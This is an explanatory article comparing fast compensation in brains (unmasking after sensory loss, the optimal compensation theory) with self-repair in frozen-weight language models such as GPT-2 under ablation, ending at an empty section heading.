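# Fast compensation in brains and self-repair in neural networks with frozen weights

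## What is compensation without relearning?

In brains and artificial neural networks, compensation is whatever lets a system keep doing a task after losing a part that normally helps with it. Some compensation involves learning, in which connections between neurons change and performance recovers over hours or months. Compensation can also happen without learning, because the parts downstream of a silenced part receive different inputs and therefore respond differently. Neuroscientists see both kinds when they damage or silence brain tissue. Since 2022, researchers who study how language models work internally have seen compensation without learning in networks that cannot learn while they run.

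In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced part of the parietal cortex in one hemisphere of four rhesus monkeys. The monkeys reported a visual judgement by looking left or right. At first they chose the side opposite the silenced cortex too rarely. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the cortex stayed silenced until the session ended.

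The other case concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of the final step to three components, called attention heads, that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads and found a somewhat larger loss, 0.28 from a margin of 2.57. At those average margins, "Mary" goes from about 13 times as probable as "John" to about 10 times.

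The two results look alike, but the monkeys could have learned something during those few hundred trials. Jeurissen and colleagues leave the mechanism open but suspect some rapid form of plasticity, meaning change in the connections between neurons. GPT-2 could not have learned this way because its connection weights were fixed throughout the test.

### State and parameters

A network's state is its activity, meaning the firing rates of neurons in a brain or the numbers that pass through an artificial network as it processes an input. Its parameters determine how activity in one place affects activity in another. These are mainly the strengths of synapses and the excitability of cells in a brain, and the weights in an artificial network. State changes with every new input, while parameters change when the system learns, grows or adapts. A network has frozen weights if its parameters do not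 change while it runs or is tested.

*Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) uses two neurons to show the difference between a change of parameter and a change of state. Each neuron fires at 150 spikes per second, and a downstream area adds the two rates to get a signal of 300. If one neuron dies, the sum drops to 150. The downstream area could restore the signal by doubling the weight it gives to the survivor, which would change a parameter, or the survivor could double its firing rate, which would change the state. This increase in firing needs no practice if the two neurons already inhibited each other, because the death of one ends its inhibition of the other.

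Fast compensation is a change in activity that offsets a loss while every synapse or weight stays the same. Plastic recovery is a return of function that depends on changed synapses, excitability or weights. Fast compensation is usually quick, but its definition depends on what changed, regardless of how long the change took.

A changed parameter can outlast the damage that prompted it, whereas a purely reactive change of state ends when its cause does. If an experimenter restores GPT-2's three heads, the next run matches any run from before the test. In the three monkeys that received a silencing drug, the early bias weakened from one session to the next, even though the sessions were days apart and the drug was gone in between. The monkeys' brains must have stored that improvement, so at least this slower part of their compensation was plastic recovery.

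Signals can flow differently through a network even when its parameters stay fixed. In *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues (2026) used light to probe how strongly excitatory neurons in one area of mouse cortex influenced one another. The pattern of influence was different during a navigation task than outside it, mainly in the phase when the mouse saw cues and decided. They propose that circuits adjust their effective connections quickly while the anatomical wiring stays the same. If so, finding that neuron A drives neuron B more strongly after an injury does not show that anything grew between them.

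### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and its position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream. The final stream is therefore the sum of this starting representation and every layer's output.

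Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In each head, one pair of weight matrices determines how strongly the head attends to each earlier position, and a second pair determines what it copies from there. The matrices are parameters, but the pattern of attention is state, because the model computes it again for every input. A head can therefore attend to different positions after an ablation upstream, even though no weights have changed. The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small two-layer network of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

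LayerNorm rescales the residual stream by its own size, so that components receive a signal of roughly standard magnitude. Many newer models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. The margin of 2.57 above is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

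The final stream is a sum, so researchers who hold the last normalization fixed can calculate how much each component adds to a given logit. This amount is the component's direct effect. It excludes the component's influence through later components that read its output. The total effect includes that influence, because it is the whole change in the logit when researchers disable the component and let everything after it respond.

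### Lesion, inactivation, ablation

A lesion permanently destroys brain tissue. Surgeons remove the tissue by suction, or inject a toxin that kills neurons and can spare the fibres passing through. Bell and Bultitude (2018) point out in *Methods matter* that animals then need a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing, and the brain may reorganize in the meantime. Damage also spreads along connections. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) report in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that when experimenters destroy the primary auditory cortex, part of the thalamus that supplies it degenerates too.

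Inactivation silences tissue temporarily. The drug muscimol takes about 10 to 20 minutes to reach full effect and wears off after a few hours, though some effects can last for a day. Cooling works within several minutes. Optogenetics, which uses light-sensitive proteins in neurons, can switch activity off within milliseconds. Shorter inactivation leaves less time for reorganization, but Slonina and colleagues warn that some plasticity can occur very rapidly. Drugs and cooling may affect neighbouring areas, and any of these methods may leave part of the target active.

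Ablation is the corresponding operation on an artificial network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note the parallel with standard methods in neuroscience. While the model processes an input, the researcher replaces the output of one component with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with the value it takes on some other input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones, so they used averages.

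Ablating part of a neural network is more like temporarily inactivating a brain region than lesioning it, because the effect is immediate and ends with the run. Ablation also gives the experimenter more control than either method, because it removes exactly the chosen output and allows a comparison with the intact network on the same input.

### What a small effect can mean

Experimenters remove a part to learn what it does. If performance collapses, the part probably mattered, although the collapse may come from disturbance to another region. If performance barely changes, either the part contributes little to the task, or it contributes a lot and something else compensated for its removal.

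Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. Removing either circuit alone does no harm, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the model fails when both are removed. GPT-2's name-copying heads behave much like this. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three heads together with eight others that stand in for them, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look the same on standard measures of a component's importance in the intact network, including the effect of ablating it alone.

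Brain research has the same difficulty. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which briefly silencing a sensory or motor area caused profound deficits, but animals with permanent lesions there had no deficits or recovered within days. Such recovery may mean that the area was never directly involved, or that another area took over. Jeurissen and colleagues, who use inactivation themselves, conclude that a negative result from it does not rule out a causal role.

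In language models, the gap between a component's direct and total effect measures compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing downstream changed, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

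The term "self-repair" is misleading if taken literally, because it describes an effect on the output and nothing is actually repaired. The head stays disabled for the whole run, no weights change, and part of the effect can come from LayerNorm, which divides by a smaller number once the residual stream has shrunk. On some inputs the downstream change overshoots, and the model does better without the head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of the components that appear to make repairs were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

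### How long each process takes

Brains have many more ways to compensate than frozen networks do, and the processes overlap in time. The fastest act through neural activity alone. Neurons that feed back on one another can correct a disturbance within milliseconds. Slonina and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing inhibitory cells in one layer of cortex caused a net increase in inhibitory cell activity in the layers downstream. Similarly, *Embodied sensorimotor control* reports that when a pulse of light disturbs preparatory activity in the premotor cortex of mice, the activity either returns rapidly to its course towards the animal's choice or switches to the other choice.

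Divisive normalization is another process of this sort. It divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group. In the form that *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives, a neuron with input drive $s_i$ responds with

$$\frac{\gamma\, s_i^{\,n}}{\rho^{\,n} + \sum_k s_k^{\,n}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $n$ are constants and the sum runs over the group. If some members fall silent, the denominator shrinks and the others respond more strongly to the same input.

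Release from inhibition can look slower, partly because it takes time to measure. *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss* (Qi, Kaas and Reed, 2014) reports that after a loss of sensation, some neurons responded to new patches of skin as soon as they could be tested. The lost input had been driving inhibitory cells, which had kept other, existing inputs too weak to make the neurons fire. *Afferent Fiber Remodeling in the Somatosensory Thalamus of Mice* notes that when a local anaesthetic causes the loss, such responses emerge within a few minutes and last several hours.

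Other processes alter the synapses. Short-term plasticity changes their strength for milliseconds to minutes (*Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity*). Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, can begin within seconds to minutes and last for days or longer (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017, *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*). Synaptic scaling takes hours to days. It multiplies all of a neuron's incoming synaptic strengths by the same factor, which preserves their ratios (*Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*). New growth is slower still. After a stroke, axons begin to sprout near the damage within the first week, and the result is clear on anatomical maps at one month (*The Implications of Microglial Regulation in Neuroplasticity-Dependent Stroke Recovery*).

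| Process | Usual timescale | What changes | Possible with frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent dynamics | Milliseconds upward | Activity | Yes in a recurrent network; within one pass of a transformer, signals only run forward |
| Divisive normalization | Milliseconds | Activity | Yes; LayerNorm and RMSNorm also rescale by overall size |
| Release from inhibition | Immediate to minutes | Activity | Yes, where a later component opposed the lost signal |
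| Short-term synaptic change | Milliseconds to minutes | Synaptic strength, briefly | No |
| Hebbian change | Starts in seconds to minutes, can last days or longer | Synaptic strength | No |
| Synaptic scaling | Hours to days | Strength of all of a neuron's inputs | No |
| Sprouting | Weeks to months | The connections themselves | No |
| Practice | Days to months | Synapses, and sometimes the method of doing the task | Only if training resumes |

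The table shows why a quick recovery is weak evidence that synapses stayed fixed. In the hippocampus, a region that represents an animal's location, one form of plasticity needs only one trial and works over seconds. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that within one lap of a track, previously silent neurons there abruptly began to respond to particular places.

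The synapse between nerve and muscle in flies offers a still closer parallel to compensation. *MCTP is an ER-resident calcium sensor that stabilizes synaptic transmission* reports that when a toxin partly blocks the muscle's receptors, the muscle's response to a nerve impulse drops at first. Over the next ten minutes, with the toxin still present, the nerve ending releases more transmitter until the response returns to its original size. The synapse itself has changed, though an observer who saw only the recovered response might take it for a change of state.

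Compensation can also last a long time without relearning. The responses that appear under local anaesthetic last for hours but need no new connections, because a change of state can persist for as long as the loss that causes it. Frozen weights rule out relearning in a neural network, but in a brain, an experimenter needs evidence other than timing to show that the synapses did not change.

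## What appears when the brain loses a sensory input?

After a loss of sensation, some neurons soon respond to new patches of skin through inputs they already had, which neuroscientists call unmasking. It is a leading candidate mechanism for fast compensation in the brain, because axons cannot grow new connections in a few minutes. It is less clear how much of the slower change that follows is also unmasking, and whether the new responses help the animal.

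### How inhibition hides an input

Most of the evidence comes from the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals and contains a map of the body in which neighbouring fingers lie side by side. Each neuron there has a receptive field, the area of skin where a touch makes it fire. Merzenich, Nelson and colleagues (1984) note in *Somatosensory Cortical Map Changes Following Digit Amputation in Adult Monkeys* that in owl monkeys, a field on the palm side of one finger rarely extends onto another. Mowery and Garraghty (2023), in *Adult neuroplasticity employs developmental mechanisms*, review evidence that the wiring is less selective, with a single axon from the thalamus branching over a wider area of cortex than the map's fine detail would suggest.

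Inhibition helps keep the receptive fields narrow. Signals from the middle finger excite both a neuron in that finger's part of the map and nearby inhibitory cells, which release the transmitter GABA and inhibit the neuron. Some of this inhibition must be present all the time, because otherwise a touch to the ring finger alone could make the neuron fire. When the main input stops, the inhibitory cells also lose the signals that excite them, as Orczyk and Garraghty (2015) explain in *Reconciling Homeostatic and Use-Dependent Plasticity in the Context of Somatosensory Deprivation*.

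Some invented numbers show why no synapse has to change for a weaker input to get through. Let a touch deliver excitation $e$ to the neuron against a steady inhibition $h$, so that its response is

$$r = \max(0,\; e - h)$$

If a neuron receives an input of 10 from the middle finger and 3 from the ring finger, and inhibition subtracts 4 from each, the neuron responds to the middle finger with 6 and does not respond to the ring finger. If the middle finger's nerve is then cut and the inhibition falls to 1, the input from the ring finger is still 3, but the neuron now responds to it with 2.

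If this account is right, blocking inhibition should enlarge receptive fields even when every nerve is intact. Several groups tested this with bicuculline, a drug that blocks one type of GABA receptor, and Mowery and Garraghty report that the receptive fields of cortical neurons grew. They also describe an experiment in which Schroeder and colleagues stimulated whole nerves of the hand strongly enough to reveal hidden inputs. In the cortex that normally responds to the median nerve, which serves the palm side of the thumb, the index finger and most of the middle finger, they found hidden inputs from the radial nerve, which serves the back of the hand, but none from the ulnar nerve. After a median nerve cut, most of the new responses come from skin that the radial nerve serves, as one would predict from the hidden inputs in the intact brain.

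### Cut nerves and lost fingers

Some of the earliest evidence came from below the cortex. Wall and Egger studied adult rats with damage to the dorsal columns, tracts of the spinal cord that carry touch signals, and reported that the map of the body in the thalamus changed. In experiments of this kind, neurons that had lost their usual input responded to parts of the body whose pathways were intact, sometimes immediately. Because damage to central pathways can have effects of its own, later researchers cut nerves in the limbs instead.

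Merzenich and his collaborators cut the median nerve in adult monkeys. Most of the nerve's area in the cortex stopped responding, but neurons in scattered patches immediately responded to other skin, including the backs of the same fingers. *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983) reports that two to nine months after the cut, inputs from the surrounding skin occupied the whole area. If latent inputs make this possible, removing them too should prevent it. Orczyk and Garraghty describe a test of this in squirrel monkeys. Experimenters cut the radial nerve together with either the median or the ulnar nerve, and large zones of cortex were still unresponsive 3 to 11 months later.

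Amputating a finger removes the inputs from both its front and its back. Merzenich and colleagues mapped the hand area of an adult owl monkey's brain, amputated the monkey's middle finger about three weeks later, and mapped the area again 62 days after the amputation. At all 42 recording sites in the finger's former territory, neurons now responded to other skin, mostly the facing tips of the neighbouring fingers and the nearby palm. The index finger's area had grown from 1.02 to 1.84 square millimetres and the ring finger's from 0.99 to 1.63, while the areas for the thumb and little finger had changed little. The expansion was mostly limited to within 500 to 700 micrometres of the old borders. Another monkey that lost one finger, and two that lost two fingers, still had a zone that no touch to the skin could activate.

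Calford and Tweedale (1988), in *Immediate and chronic changes in responses of somatosensory cortex in adult flying-fox*, amputated the one exposed digit on the forelimb of this large bat and recorded straight away. Their recordings could therefore show which changes were immediate, which a map made two months later cannot. The neurons that had served the digit responded immediately to adjoining parts of the digit, hand, arm and wing. In *Acute changes in cutaneous receptive fields in primary somatosensory cortex*, Calford and Tweedale describe a further experiment on the bat's thumb, where the new receptive fields were large and lay on areas such as the wrist and forearm. The effect also occurs in primates. Calford and Tweedale (1991), in *Immediate expansion of receptive fields of neurons in area 3b*, studied five macaques, and in the two that lost a finger, new fields extended from the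 wound, often onto adjacent fingers.

New responses in the cortex may come partly from unmasking lower in the sensory pathway. In an experiment that Orczyk and Garraghty describe, researchers numbed some of a rat's whiskers with lidocaine while they recorded from the brainstem, thalamus and cortex. Within three to five minutes, neurons at all three levels began to respond to neighbouring whiskers, and no level changed before the others.

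The extent of the immediate change also varies between animals. Oliveira, Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancement of median nerve regeneration by mesenchymal stem cells engraftment*, cut the median nerve of three rats whose other main forelimb nerves they had already cut. Neurons changed their responses within the session at 16 of the 55 recording sites in the median nerve's territory, including 3 of 27 sites in one rat and 8 of 8 in another.

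### From crude fields to an orderly map

The receptive fields that appear immediately after the loss are large and disorderly. In a normal map, the further apart two neurons are, the less their fields overlap. Merzenich and colleagues found this relation grossly abnormal just after they cut the median nerve. Over the following weeks and months, the fields shrank, the relation returned to normal, and a crude, partial map of the backs of the fingers became complete.

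The pace differs between species. In the flying fox, the enlarged fields shrank within a week until they covered only the skin around the wound. Calford and Tweedale attribute this shrinkage to a return of inhibition. Raccoons changed more slowly. *Reorganization of raccoon somatosensory cortex following removal of the fifth digit* (1982) reports that neurons fired more readily and tended to have smaller fields 16 weeks after the loss of a digit than at 8 weeks.

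Unmasking explains why large fields appear, but not how an orderly map of new inputs develops over months. Drug experiments on monkeys suggest that the two stages have different causes. Many synapses cannot strengthen without NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate. Mowery and Garraghty report that when researchers blocked these receptors, a nerve injury still produced the immediate responses but not the later stage. This is better evidence than speed alone that the first responses need no learning.

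It does not prove that every synapse stayed the same, because some forms of plasticity do not need NMDA receptors. Mowery and Garraghty attribute unmasking to the removal of GABA receptors from synapses, which would be a parameter change. But inhibitory cells could first fire less, which needs no such change, and the loss of receptors could then prolong the effect. Orczyk and Garraghty also cite a rat study in which, two weeks after a nerve cut, 16% fewer cells in one layer of the cortex contained detectable amounts of an enzyme that makes GABA. Slower homeostatic processes such as synaptic scaling may raise excitability further.

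A neuron that loses one input can apparently keep others that inhibit it, as well as others that excite it. In *Neuronal response properties within subregions of raccoon somatosensory cortex*, Rasmusson, Webster and Dykes recorded from three raccoons one week after amputating a digit. Neurons in the deprived cortex were more active at rest, with high or moderate activity at 42% of sites, against 18% in intact animals. Yet touching an adjacent digit suppressed their firing more often than in intact animals.

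### Does the cortex reorganize?

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the long-standing textbook view that the monkey experiments show idle areas of the adult cortex taking on a new function. They reserve "reorganisation" for cases in which an area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby affects behaviour. They argue that in the well-known cases the brain only strengthens inputs and abilities that were there before the injury.

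Their leading example is about mouse whiskers. The mouse cortex contains clusters of cells called barrels, each of which receives its main input from one whisker, though some cells in every barrel prefer a neighbouring whisker. Researchers used a small stroke to destroy the barrel for one whisker, C1. In the surrounding barrels, the share of cells that preferred C1 fell at first and then returned to its earlier level, whereas it should have risen above that level if the brain had reassigned territory. These cells' responses to C1 also stayed weak. They grew stronger only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on C1, and even then no additional cells came to prefer C1.

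This example supports Makin and Krakauer's claim that recovery used existing inputs, but it is poor evidence for fast compensation. An existing input's synapse can still change in strength. The stronger responses depended on use, and Makin and Krakauer attribute such gains to the ordinary processes that strengthen synapses, so the gains are better classed as plastic recovery.

Makin and Krakauer also argue that some map changes come from the way researchers draw maps. The usual method assigns each spot of cortex to the finger that activates it most. In one brain-scanning experiment, researchers numbed a person's index finger and mapped the other four, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over the index finger's territory. The same change appeared in scans from before the anaesthetic when the researchers left the index finger out of the comparison. The spots had responded to several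 fingers all along, but the method had shown only the strongest response.

This criticism applies less directly to the monkey recordings. Merzenich and colleagues recorded the full receptive field at each site, so a neuron that responded to two fingers before the amputation should have shown a field on both. Such fields were rare. But they defined fields with very light touches and could have missed weak responses. The recordings are good evidence that neurons came to respond more easily to touch on neighbouring skin, but they do not show that the input from that skin was new.

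After monkeys lost sensation in an arm, several groups found that the hand area of the cortex responded to touch on the face. This is harder to explain without new wiring, because the hand and face areas have few connections across their border and the responses spread too far to come from a small shift between fingers. Makin and Krakauer point to later experiments in which silencing the cuneate nucleus, the part of the brainstem that relays touch from the hand, removed the responses to the face, while silencing the face area of the cortex did not. The change therefore seems to be in the brainstem, where face signals join the hand's old route to the cortex. This is evidence against new wiring in the cortex, but the hand area still receives stronger signals from the face than before.

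The strongest example of a new function comes from newborn ferrets. Researchers rerouted signals from the eye to the auditory part of the thalamus, and the auditory cortex developed a map of visual orientations. When they later destroyed that cortex, the ferrets could no longer detect light through the rerouted pathway. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex supported visual behaviour here, but argue that the task required only detecting light, which a general ability to process signals could explain, and that such rerouting never occurs naturally.

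Part of the disagreement is about what the word "reorganization" means. Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, agrees that losing an input unmasks existing connections. But he argues that unmasking is a form of functional reorganization because it changes how neurons respond to a stimulus, as Askham (2025) reports in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*. Makin and Krakauer insist that the disagreement is not only about terminology, because they deny that a damaged brain can give an area an ability for which it had no prior capacity. *Cortical Reorganization after Limb Loss* (2024) notes a lack of consensus among basic and clinical researchers about how the brain changes after amputation.

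### Scans before and after an amputation

Most human studies compare people who have lost a limb with people who have not, so they cannot show what the brain's map of the body looked like in an amputee before the loss. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found that a map of the missing fingers persists decades after the loss of an arm, but they too had no scans from before the loss.

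Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, solved this problem by finding patients who were about to lose an arm. Over seven years they recruited 18 candidates, scanned six before surgery and completed the study with three. They scanned these three people twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one of them a year and a half after the amputation and another five years after. For comparison, they scanned 16 people with both arms on a similar schedule for six months. During the scans, participants moved individual fingers, their lips and their toes. After surgery, the three patients tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could all still feel.

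The maps changed little. For each finger, the researchers compared brain activity before surgery with activity six months after it, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. They also trained a classifier on scans from before the amputation to tell the fingers apart, then tested it on later scans of brain activity for the missing hand. It was right 90% of the time for the person scanned after a year and a half, 67% for the person scanned after five years, and 89% for the third person after six months, all well above chance. Activity for the lips did not move into the hand area. Some analyses suggested that the fingers had become slightly harder to tell apart.

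Godde raises two objections in Askham's article. All three patients had conditions that damaged the arm, so they may have lost some sensation before the first scan, and their maps may already have changed. Schone and colleagues found normal hand activity before surgery, although one patient had poor control of the fingers. Godde also points out that trying to move a hand activates the cortex from within the brain, whereas the monkey studies mapped responses to touch. Makin, who led the scanning study, answers that moving the lips does stimulate touch receptors, and that the lip map did not shift.

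Her answer addresses the claim that the face takes over the hand area, but it has little bearing on the skin next to the amputation. The scanner measured activity in cubes two millimetres wide, while the borders in Merzenich's owl monkeys moved by less than one millimetre. These distances are not directly comparable, because human brains are larger and these patients lost a whole arm. Even so, the scans are much stronger evidence against a large takeover than against local unmasking. The brain can keep its map of the missing hand while some neurons in that map also respond to other skin.

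### When a new response is useful

A neuron that responds to the ring finger cannot restore sensation in a lost middle finger, because no signals arrive from the missing skin. Any benefit would have to come from better use of the signals that remain. Makin and Krakauer report that people who have lost a finger do not detect lighter touches or finer patterns with the fingers beside it.

Temporary loss gave a different result. In *Blocking Tactile Input to One Finger Using Anaesthetic Enhances Touch Perception*, Dempsey-Jones, Themistocleous and colleagues (2019) used anaesthetic injections to numb the right index finger of 12 volunteers for about an hour on each of two consecutive days. The volunteers judged by touch whether the grooves of a plastic grating ran along or across a fingertip. On the day after the second injection, the narrowest grooves they could judge reliably with the adjacent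 middle finger were 0.37 millimetres narrower than at the start. For the other five fingers tested, they were on average 0.23 millimetres wider. Three or four days later, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Two more groups of 12 trained the middle finger, one with the index finger numbed and the other after a dummy injection of salt water. In the numbed group, the benefit of training spread more to the index and ring fingers of the other hand, but this advantage had also gone by the last test.

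Unmasking may have started these improvements, but it cannot fully explain them. The anaesthetic lasted at most three hours, so the index finger's input had returned long before the next day's test. If only the brain's state had changed, the improvements would have ended with the numbness. If the extra responses themselves sharpened touch, people with a missing finger should keep the benefit for as long as the finger is gone. A short-lived form of plasticity fits both findings better.

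New responses could even be misleading, because later brain areas may go on interpreting activity in the old way. Makin and Krakauer describe a man with paralysed limbs and no feeling in his hand who felt touches on that hand when researchers stimulated its area of his cortex. If strong signals from the face reached that area, he might be expected to feel them in his hand too. Some amputees do report feeling a touch to the face on their missing hand, but in controlled experiments amputees report such sensations no more often than people with both hands do. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, likewise found that pain in a missing limb was independent of remapping. The new responses may be too weak to affect what people feel.

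A latent input is more likely to help when it suits what the area already does. In hearing cats, one part of the auditory cortex helps locate sounds, and a few of its neurons also respond to visual stimuli. Makin and Krakauer describe a study of three cats that lost their hearing shortly after birth, in which more of the area's neurons responded to visual stimuli. When researchers cooled this area on one side of the brain, the deaf cats almost entirely failed to locate visual targets on the opposite side, while hearing cats located them as well as before. The deaf cats had come to depend on the area for this task, although without cooling they were no better at it than hearing cats.

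## How can a circuit with fixed synapses make up for lost neurons?

A neuron that loses its sensory input can sometimes respond to a different input, but if the neuron dies, other neurons have to supply its share of the signal. Barrett and colleagues propose that circuits can do this almost instantly with their existing synapses. In their theory, called optimal compensation, the connections that divide the signal among healthy neurons also redistribute it among the survivors.

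### How neurons share a signal

The theory starts from a readout, the estimate of a signal that a downstream area can form by adding up firing rates:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i D_i\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$, and $D_i$ is the weight that the downstream area gives it. If the true signal is $x$, the population does its job well when this loss is small:

$$E = (x - \hat{x})^2 + \beta\, C(r)$$

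The first term is the squared error of the readout. The second is a penalty on firing, weighted by $\beta$. The penalty is smaller when the neurons fire few spikes and those spikes are spread across many neurons.

In the earlier example, two neurons each fire at 150 spikes per second. Rates of 300 and 0 would give the same readout and therefore the same error, so the cost term determines how the neurons divide the work. If that term is $r_1^2 + r_2^2$, it equals 45,000 when the rates are equal and 90,000 when one neuron does all the firing. When neuron 1 dies, its rate is stuck at zero, and the loss is smallest when neuron 2 roughly doubles its rate.

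The compensation is not quite exact, because the loss penalizes high rates. Minimizing the loss gives each of the two neurons a rate of $x/(2+\beta)$, or a single survivor a rate of $x/(1+\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the pair produces a readout of 298.5 and the survivor produces 297.0.

### How the survivors find the right rate

These sums identify the best firing rates but leave open how neurons could reach them. Barrett and colleagues derive a circuit from a single rule, that a neuron fires only if its spike would reduce the loss. A spike from neuron $i$ adds $D_i$ to the readout. If the cost is negligible, this reduces the loss when

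$$D_i\,(x - \hat{x}) > \tfrac{1}{2} D_i^2$$

The left side behaves like the neuron's voltage and the right side like its firing threshold, so the voltage tracks the error in the readout. When another neuron $k$ fires, the readout rises by $D_k$, so the voltage of neuron $i$ should fall by $D_i D_k$. An inhibitory synapse of that fixed strength produces this drop. Neurons that push the readout in the same direction therefore inhibit one another, while neurons with opposite weights excite one another.

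In the two-neuron circuit, the incoming signal raises both voltages until one neuron reaches threshold and spikes. The spike corrects the readout, resets that neuron's voltage and inhibits the other neuron, so the two tend to take turns. If one dies, the other is no longer inhibited by it, so it reaches threshold sooner and fires twice as often. The uncorrected error is enough to drive this increase, so the surviving neuron needs no information about the other's death.

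Barrett and colleagues also simulated a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. The excitatory cells receive the signal as excitation, and the inhibitory cells carry the readout back to them as inhibition. When the readout is accurate, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, a condition known as tight balance. When the network lost 75% of its excitatory cells, the inhibitory cells received less input and passed on less inhibition, so the surviving excitatory cells fired faster until inhibition matched the signal again. The readout also stayed accurate when the network lost 75% of its inhibitory cells.

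Divisive normalization likewise raises the responses of surviving neurons when their neighbours fall silent, but this circuit raises them by the amount needed to preserve the readout. To do so, its synapses must already match the readout weights. A brain would have to develop or learn this wiring beforehand. Simple forms of plasticity can produce it in simulations, so plasticity may build a circuit that later compensates for lost neurons without further synaptic changes.

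### The recovery boundary

Changes in firing rates cannot make up for every loss. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary and demonstrate it in a network of 32 neurons that represents two signals at once, with each neuron having one weight per signal. The network coped with the loss of a quarter of its neurons. When they removed half, including every neuron with a negative weight for the first signal, the network could no longer represent that signal's negative values, because the remaining neurons' firing rates could not fall below zero. The second signal was largely unaffected.

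At this boundary the balance of excitation and inhibition breaks down. A neuron with too much excitation can correct the error by firing, but one with too much inhibition has no equivalent response.

The limit depends on which neurons die as well as how many. When Barrett and colleagues removed neurons at random, the same network tolerated the loss of 70 to 80% of them. This fell to 40 to 50% when no neuron could fire faster than 80 spikes per second, because the few remaining neurons have to carry the whole signal. Damage to a patch of brain where neighbouring neurons have similar roles could therefore do more harm than a larger but scattered loss.

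Some circuits have no spare capacity. If four neurons represent wind direction and their weights point in four perpendicular directions, the circuit cannot compensate for the death of even one. The dead neuron's neighbours do not fire faster, because the product of perpendicular weights is zero and the dead neuron therefore never inhibited them. The wind-sensing system of crickets and cockroaches seems to work this way. When experimenters killed one of its neurons in cockroaches, the firing of the others did not change significantly.

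### Evidence from real neurons

Barrett and colleagues compared the theory with experiments that other researchers had done for different purposes. In goldfish, the left half of a hindbrain circuit holds the eyes to the left and the right half holds them to the right. When the left half was silenced, the fish could still hold their eyes to the right but not to the left, as the theory predicts. But almost any theory that assigns the two directions to different neurons would predict the same result.

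Recordings from the visual cortex of cats are a better test. When experimenters used the inhibitory transmitter GABA to silence neurons that preferred a particular direction of movement, nearby neurons shifted their preferences towards that direction. A model of 288 neurons showed the same shift. Some of the cats' neurons responded less to the silenced neurons' preferred direction, but no neuron in the model did. When Barrett and colleagues enlarged the model to 500 neurons, several neurons showed this weaker response.

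The theory's main prediction is that the surviving neurons will, on average, fire more in response to the signals that used to activate the lost neurons. Barrett and colleagues accept that observing otherwise would invalidate the theory. They also predict that the change is faster than the timescale of neural spiking, but in 2016 they knew of no experiment that had measured its speed. The GABA experiments were too slow to rule out plasticity. No one had examined whether excitation and inhibition become unbalanced at the recovery boundary, either.

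A later experiment shows that release from inhibition can also worsen a disruption. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports the effects of silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area, while mice were preparing a choice. Neurons there that favoured the opposite side fired less, and those that favoured the same side fired more. The extra firing strengthened the rival choice instead of replacing the missing signal, and choice activity in the frontal cortex remained biased after the silencing ended.

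The result does not refute optimal compensation, which concerns circuits that represent a signal accurately. Neurons with opposite preferences excite one another in Barrett and colleagues' circuit, but they may inhibit one another in a circuit where options compete. Whether losing inhibition compensates for damage therefore depends on which neurons were being inhibited.

### Silencing half of a motor plan

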